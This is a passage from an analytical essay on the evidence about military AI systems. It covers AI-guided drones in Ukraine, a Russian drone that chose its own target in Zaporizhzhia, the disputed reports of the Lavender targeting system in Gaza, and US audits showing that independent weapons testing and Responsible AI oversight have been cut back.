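Trench Art, a website favourable to the technology, argues that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay. The guidance spread among short-range drones in 2025 and among longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, a pilot with the call sign Mex recalls hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and says the hit would have been impossible without the guidance. His account is good evidence that guidance can determine whether a particular attack succeeds.

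The newer figures are mostly counts of successes. Varenikova (2026) reports that Ukrainian interceptors made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones from November to June. That could mean 40 hits in 50 attempts or 40 in 500, so the count doesn't show how often the interceptors succeed.

### Camouflaged targets

Automatic targeting, in which software finds the target, is harder than terminal guidance, in which a person still finds it. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the enemy camouflages them (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Military Times). He thinks it works better in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision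 to strike to an operator.

Matviyuk's figure doesn't contradict the CSIS hit rates, because it measures how often the software finds targets, before guidance begins. If software finds 45 of 100 hidden vehicles and guidance then hits 75% of those, the drones will hit about 34. Matviyuk's figure is also an estimate, but it is more credible than most because a seller has little reason to understate what the technology can do. It covers only the targets that the software misses. Civilians are in more danger when the software marks a tractor as a tank, and Matviyuk gave no figure for that mistake.

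CSIS is more optimistic, writing that AI recognition can detect decoys and camouflage that fool people, but it also lists both among the main obstacles to automatic recognition. One Ukrainian product in its study, ZIR, recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks, though correctly identifying a car doesn't establish whether it is a lawful target.

### A Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 left unusually detailed evidence. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike. Operators had sent the drone, a cheap fixed-wing model called Molniya, towards a petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to get around an apartment building, crashed into a wall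 and exploded near people sheltering there.

Wreckage from this and other Molniya attacks on the city contained Nvidia computers but no radio antennas. The computers were unencrypted, so investigators could read the code specifying which objects the drone should attack. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) also reports that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone chose its own target.

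The code is strong evidence of what the designers wanted the drone to do, but it can't show how often the drone does it. The deaths may not have resulted from a recognition error, since the drone seems to have crashed on its way to the target. A more reliable drone would have avoided the building and attacked propane tanks at a civilian petrol station, which would also have been dangerous.

About half a dozen drones flew in that wave. The city's acting mayor told CNN that Russian drones hit petrol stations there 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July. Outsiders don't know how many of these drones chose their own targets, or how many others crashed in fields. The commander of the city's air defences, Serhiy Minaiev, believes the Russians are looking for the system's mistakes so they can fix them. If so, they are testing it on the city's inhabitants, though they may not learn much from each flight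 because a drone without a radio sends no video back.

### The reports about Lavender

The best-known dispute in Gaza concerns Lavender, a system that reportedly marked people as targets. The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described it in April 2024, in an investigation reprinted in TRANSCEND Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024). Their sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said the army trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that the system then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, they said, it marked 37,000 people.

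The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and judged Lavender 90% accurate in identifying links with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the target was a man.

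The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. In its statement, *IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian*, the IDF denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It calls the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) opens with a line calling some of the claims "baseless in fact".

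Part of the denial is about what the rules require, while the officers' account is about what they say happened, so they could both be accurate. The claim that the military doesn't try to predict who is a militant is harder to accept. In 2023 the head of an Israeli military AI centre gave a lecture about a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, according to footage that +972 and Local Call obtained. The speaker stressed that people make the final decisions, and the lecture isn't evidence that officers skipped their checks.

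Many outlets repeated the story, but that adds little confirmation. The Guardian's report, for example, relied on the same sources as +972's, according to The Conversation. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' account, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge such claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders. However, the officers had first-hand experience, and some defended the system, so they weren't simply critics looking for faults. Human Rights Watch (2024) separately found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

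### What the sample check could establish

If the officers' account is right, the check was a sensible first step. If 270 names in a random sample of 300 were correct, the share of correct names on the whole list would probably be between 86% and 93%. But a 10% error rate on a list of 37,000 would still mean 3,700 people wrongly marked for attack.

The result would apply only to the list that the staff sampled. One officer said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". For example, if 90% of the names on a list of 15,000 were right, and a lower threshold added another 15,000 of which only 60% were right, the longer list would contain 7,500 mistakes, an error rate of 25%. Officers might still quote the 10% error rate from the earlier check.

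The check also depended on how the staff decided which names were correct. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers whom the team had loosely classed as Hamas operatives. If the staff used an equally loose definition, they would have counted such workers as correct identifications. According to another officer, most mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to someone else, such as a relative. Staff who relied on the same phone records would have missed these mistakes, and a militant could also give his phone away after the check.

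The 10% figure doesn't include civilians killed in the strikes, so even a perfect list of militants wouldn't show how many died. The officers said that the army usually bombed marked men in their homes, often with their families there and sometimes when the man himself was out. They said it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The 20-second review could have helped very little. Suppose 100 of 1,000 marked people are mistakes and 20 of those are women. Removing the women leaves 80 mistakes among 980 people, which lowers the error rate only from 10% to 8.2%. A longer review was feasible, because 100 analysts working ten hours a day could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names in less than three weeks. The officers had almost no other information in front of them, which is enough to explain why the mistakes got through, even without automation bias.

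### Why combat seldom yields a failure rate

Armed forces rarely publish how many times a weapon has been used, which is needed to calculate its failure rate. Units and companies are more likely to publish successes. *Ukranian Drones* reports more than 1,000 combat flights by Bumblebee drones, but this figure comes from the manufacturer's pamphlet and doesn't show how many flights resulted in hits. Ukrainian brigades post videos of another drone, the Hornet, striking Russian convoys, but Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* notes that it is very hard to tell what part AI played in those strikes. The maker declined to discuss the drone's piloting system, and the Ukrainian army didn't reply.

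Even the unit that launches a drone often doesn't learn what it hit. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 launches, 700 drones hit the marked object, 98 miss harmlessly, two hit something else and 200 disappear. The hit rate is between 70% and 90%, which is precise enough for many purposes. But the rate of strikes on the wrong object could be from 0.2% to 20.2%.

Armed forces have good reasons to keep performance data secret. If Ukraine published its hit rates against each type of camouflage, Russia would learn which types work best. But secrecy also makes it harder to identify bad products. Toh and Ayoub write in *The Business of Military AI* (2026) that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested, and they question whether even the Pentagon can get the data it needs from companies whose systems are proprietary.

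Makers also benefit from reporting impressive numbers. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". He was speaking loosely about military advantage, but a drone that hits 10% of the time can become at most ten times as likely to hit.

Finally, the conditions change quickly. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that the share of drones used by Ukraine's National Guard that are controlled through an optical fibre has grown from about a fifth to 70%. Jamming doesn't work on these drones, so a comparison of guided drones with jammed radio drones may already be out of date. The head of AI at Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology accelerator, told Euromaidan Press that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. An average over a year of launches may therefore not match the results in any single month.

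### What combat can show

Combat data have a great advantage over test data because the enemy is really trying to make the weapon fail. A buyer could learn more from failures in combat than from many successful test flights. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern. In Ukraine, Russian jamming cut the drone's communications. Skydio's staff visited the country more than 30 times in two years and used what they learned to develop a drone that resists jamming. Toh and Ayoub report that autonomous drones from other American start-ups were also error-prone in Ukraine and easy to jam.

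Feedback can also be fast, and a yearly test programme could not keep up with it. Ukraine's Zvook system uses microphones and machine learning to recognise approaching drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type appears, Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings, and can then update every station remotely.

A unit can detect a large improvement in hit rate with few launches. It could choose at random whether to send a guided or an unguided drone against each suitable target. If 15 of 20 guided drones and 3 of 20 unguided ones hit, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 3,000 comparisons. So the claim that guidance helps pilots is easy to check and probably true, even if 75% is too high. Checking a claim that guided drones rarely hit civilians would take thousands of launches with known outcomes.

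### What a usable record would contain

A usable record would start before each launch, so that nobody could leave out failures later. The unit would log the software version, the weather, any jamming, what the pilot believed the target was and whether civilians were nearby. It would also log cancelled flights and drones that never reached the target. After each flight, it would save the video and record separately whether the drone hit the marked object and what that object turned out to be.

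"Unknown" would have to be a permitted outcome. In the example above, the force could pick 50 of the 200 lost drones at random and send another drone to find out what each had hit. If none had hit the wrong object, the force could be 95% confident that at most about 12 of the 200 had, which would reduce the highest plausible rate of wrong strikes from 20.2% to about 1.4%. These follow-up flights would be dangerous and some would fail, so the result would still have to include the remaining unknowns.

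Someone other than the crew and the manufacturer should judge the videos, preferably without knowing which software version the drone carried. The force could keep the results secret from the enemy and still show them to its own testers and commanders. It should report them separately for each software version, season and type of terrain.

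## Audits of the offices that test and oversee

Unlike combat videos, American weapons tests have had independent oversight since 1983, when Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. It did so after scandals over weak testing, including one over M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam. The director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress, not to the people buying the weapon.

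### What an independent test office does

The armed services run their own operational tests, and the test office checks them. The office keeps an oversight list of weapons programmes, which by law must include the major ones, and its director can add others. According to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, the office makes sure that each listed programme's plan includes adequate tests, confirms that they took place and evaluates the results.

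Independence matters because a programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, and a failed test hurts both. Suppose a manager has the budget for 60 test flights of a drone that looks for military vehicles. The manager could fly them all at noon over empty fields, or attribute two attacks on vans to operator error. Every number in the report would be true, but readers would learn little about how the drone behaves in a town. An outside office that has to approve the test plan first can insist on flights at dusk with vans present, and on a fixed definition of failure.

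An independent adviser can approve work without properly checking it, as happened with the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. A test office therefore needs people with enough time and knowledge to examine the evidence, as well as independence.

### Cuts to the test office

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function the law doesn't require and to cut its civilian staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). From January to June 2026, its auditors compared staffing data from before and after the order and interviewed officials. They also reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that had supplied the office with analysts and managed its test data.

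| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives a higher starting figure from the same audit, 126 posts, 106 of them filled. The table may omit units that the reorganisation closed. By January 2026 the office had about half of its earlier posts by the table's count, and just over a third by the higher figure.

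The cyber team has almost recovered from the cuts, but the land warfare team has five posts instead of 19. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office also lost a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which presumably dealt with AI.

The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. Military Times mentions a particular gap in electronic warfare expertise. This could matter a great deal for AI drones, because a reviewer who knows little about jamming may not notice that the jammer in a test was too weak. For about two months after the contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses stopped, the staff also had trouble getting test data. They thought the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons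 with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

These employees have an obvious interest in getting more colleagues, and the audit found no fielded weapon with a fault that the smaller office had missed. But this is only weakly reassuring, because a smaller office is less likely to find such a fault.

### Why the oversight list shrank

The test office's oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, and others because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. The test office removed the rest because it decided that it no longer needed to oversee them. Only these last decisions could reflect a lack of staff, so the staff cuts explain at most part of the drop of 92 programmes.

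According to the table, the office's workload still grew, from about three programmes per post to almost four, and some of the posts are administrative.

In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a faster buying route called the *middle tier of acquisition*, which should take at most five years. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but the law doesn't explicitly require it to cover them. Staff worried that the services could choose the route to avoid operational tests. Another GAO audit found that the Pentagon was using the route more.

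Some of the other 95 or so programmes may have nothing ready to test, and the services may have tested others without the office. When a service does this, the organisation that wants the weapon also decides whether the tests were good enough. GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring outside oversight of this route, which seems sensible for AI weapons in particular because their makers have good reasons to want a fast route.

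Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained in a letter of 12 August that all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) gives the Pentagon's argument that the cuts to the office save money. Hegseth had estimated the savings at $300 million a year, and the two lawmakers asked in their letter for the analysis behind that figure. POGO has archived the old reports, but these don't cover new weapons.

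### Testing policy for slower weapons

An earlier audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), assessed whether the Pentagon's test policies suited fast development. The auditors compared the policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, using detailed computer models of the product, and asking users for feedback throughout. They also visited three military test organisations and read the plans of eight weapons programmes.

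The policies for buying software and urgently needed equipment reflected some of these practices, but the policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most of the spending, largely didn't. The auditors also found no evidence that any of the eight programmes had applied the practices.

GAO made 13 recommendations, mostly to rewrite the policies. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Warren and Norcross, the Pentagon hadn't addressed any of them by August 2026. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered a broader overhaul to modernise test facilities and reduce test oversight. GAO had already sent its draft to the Pentagon by then and didn't assess the new plan.

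This audit partly supports complaints about slow testing. In 2025 the Pentagon expected its major programmes to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable version. But GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine", because late tests often reveal problems that began with unrealistic plans. Removing the tests would hide those problems without fixing them. The auditors didn't measure whether the companies' practices make weapons safer.

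### Ten AI projects

The third audit, which GAO published in October 2026, examined *Responsible AI*, the Pentagon's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for this approach as nonbinding guidance, covering matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring.

The auditors sent a survey to ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The answers came in between June and August 2025. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

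- Six of the ten officials said that their teams had identified risks in operational use.
- Four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
- Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding.

The first result isn't necessarily bad, because a team that looks for risks should find some. The four projects without identified risks may therefore deserve more attention than the other six. The third result is more worrying, because Directive 3000.09 makes such monitoring a condition for fielding autonomous weapons that need senior review. But some of the projects were at an early stage, and their officials may not have made plans yet.

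The ten projects also can't represent the 378 the Pentagon had counted, and GAO warns against generalising from them. Even if the auditors had picked the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with anywhere from about 7% to 65% of all projects giving that answer.

The evidence about the staff supporting these projects is firmer because it doesn't depend on a sample. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished in April.

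A council that was supposed to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials in four parts of the Defense Department thought the council could have helped with problems they had during that time. The Marine Corps also reported that the department's Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, and the Air Force reported that companies had not been open about the data and algorithms behind their models.

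GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and fix the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October.

Even with its posts filled, the division would not be independent, because it belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is also responsible for speeding up the adoption of AI and is in charge of Agent Network. A division employee who found a serious fault in Agent Network would have to report it to an office with an interest in the project's success.

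All three audits concern the United States, so they can't show whether Britain, China or Russia oversees its AI weapons better or worse. A country that publishes its auditors' criticisms will also look worse than one that keeps them secret.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Department of War (2026) made the opposing argument in its AI strategy of 9 January. It described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and said it should treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

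The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and creates the Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements that aren't set by law. It also sets a goal of having the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. Project teams are to give operators AI, collect their feedback within days and update the software faster than an enemy can adapt.

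Hegseth presented the plan in a speech at SpaceX. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, an official account by Lopez, reports that the department would now treat barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks". Hegseth also redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities" that the department uses securely and within the law. Military Times quotes him as saying in an earlier speech, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

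There are serious reasons to test and field weapons quickly. A soldier who waits years for a better weapon has to fight with a worse one in the meantime, and test results for a two-year-old language model are of little use in judging its successor. Ukraine's experience with quick feedback from users also supports moving faster.

The strategy compares two risks without estimating either. It calls for monthly figures on how fast projects deploy AI, and for measures of use and effect on missions, but its public text includes no requirement to count mistakes or harm to civilians. The department ranks project leaders by speed and impact, so they have little reason to spend a week looking for rare failures.

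The 30-day rule would also limit what testers can find out. If they ran ten realistic, independent trials a day for the whole month without a failure, they could support a claim that a model makes a certain kind of mistake less than once in 100 tasks. To support a claim of less than once in 1,000, they would need 100 trials a day, with no time left to install the model or train its users.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, but argue that the Pentagon hasn't built the capacity to evaluate what it is now free to adopt. In May, for example, it increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators. They add that hurried tests can slow adoption, because operators will work around a system whose failures nobody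 has explained to them.

They add that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of the strategy's seven main projects and said nothing about their status. That is slightly too harsh, because the Pentagon had announced Agent Network, one of the seven, in June.

*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a 2026 legal commentary, objects that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into a "negotiable exception". The objection seems right for requirements that exist only in Pentagon policy, but not for tests that the law requires.

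The disagreement is partly about which tests to cut. When three offices review the same test plan, dropping two of the reviews would save time at little risk. Dropping the flights with civilian vans would also save time, but it would remove the only evidence about the most serious mistake. The strategy doesn't distinguish between these cuts, so the board has to, and the board reports to the under secretary who also supervises the office in charge of speeding up AI adoption.

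### Rules for buying software

Testers can only examine what the contract gives them. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main set of rules for buying software. They invented two programmes, one for an AI system and one for conventional software, and followed both through the plans and decisions the rules require. At each step they recorded whether the rules and related guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for what an AI buyer needs.

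The rules worked fairly well for frequent updates, cybersecurity and testing in general. They gave weak or no guidance on training data, tracing which version of a model came from which data, when to retrain a model and what to do if its performance drifts. Other Pentagon documents cover some of these points, but each programme office has to find the advice and decide how to apply it.

For example, an office could buy a vehicle detector without getting the right to see its training pictures. Testers then couldn't check whether the detector had been trained on their test pictures, and its score might be too high. If the contract also doesn't require the company to report each retraining, the office may not know that the model it tested is no longer the one in the drone.

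Lugo and Davis recommend a branch of the pathway for AI, with these questions added to the documents every programme already has to write. Their method can find gaps in the rules but can't show how often those gaps affect real programmes, because an experienced office may ask for the training data even when no rule requires it. That office may still have trouble passing on what it learned. In a separate review of AI purchases, GAO found that the Pentagon wasn't prepared to collect lessons about matters such as data rights and testing requirements, because its policies didn't require it to.
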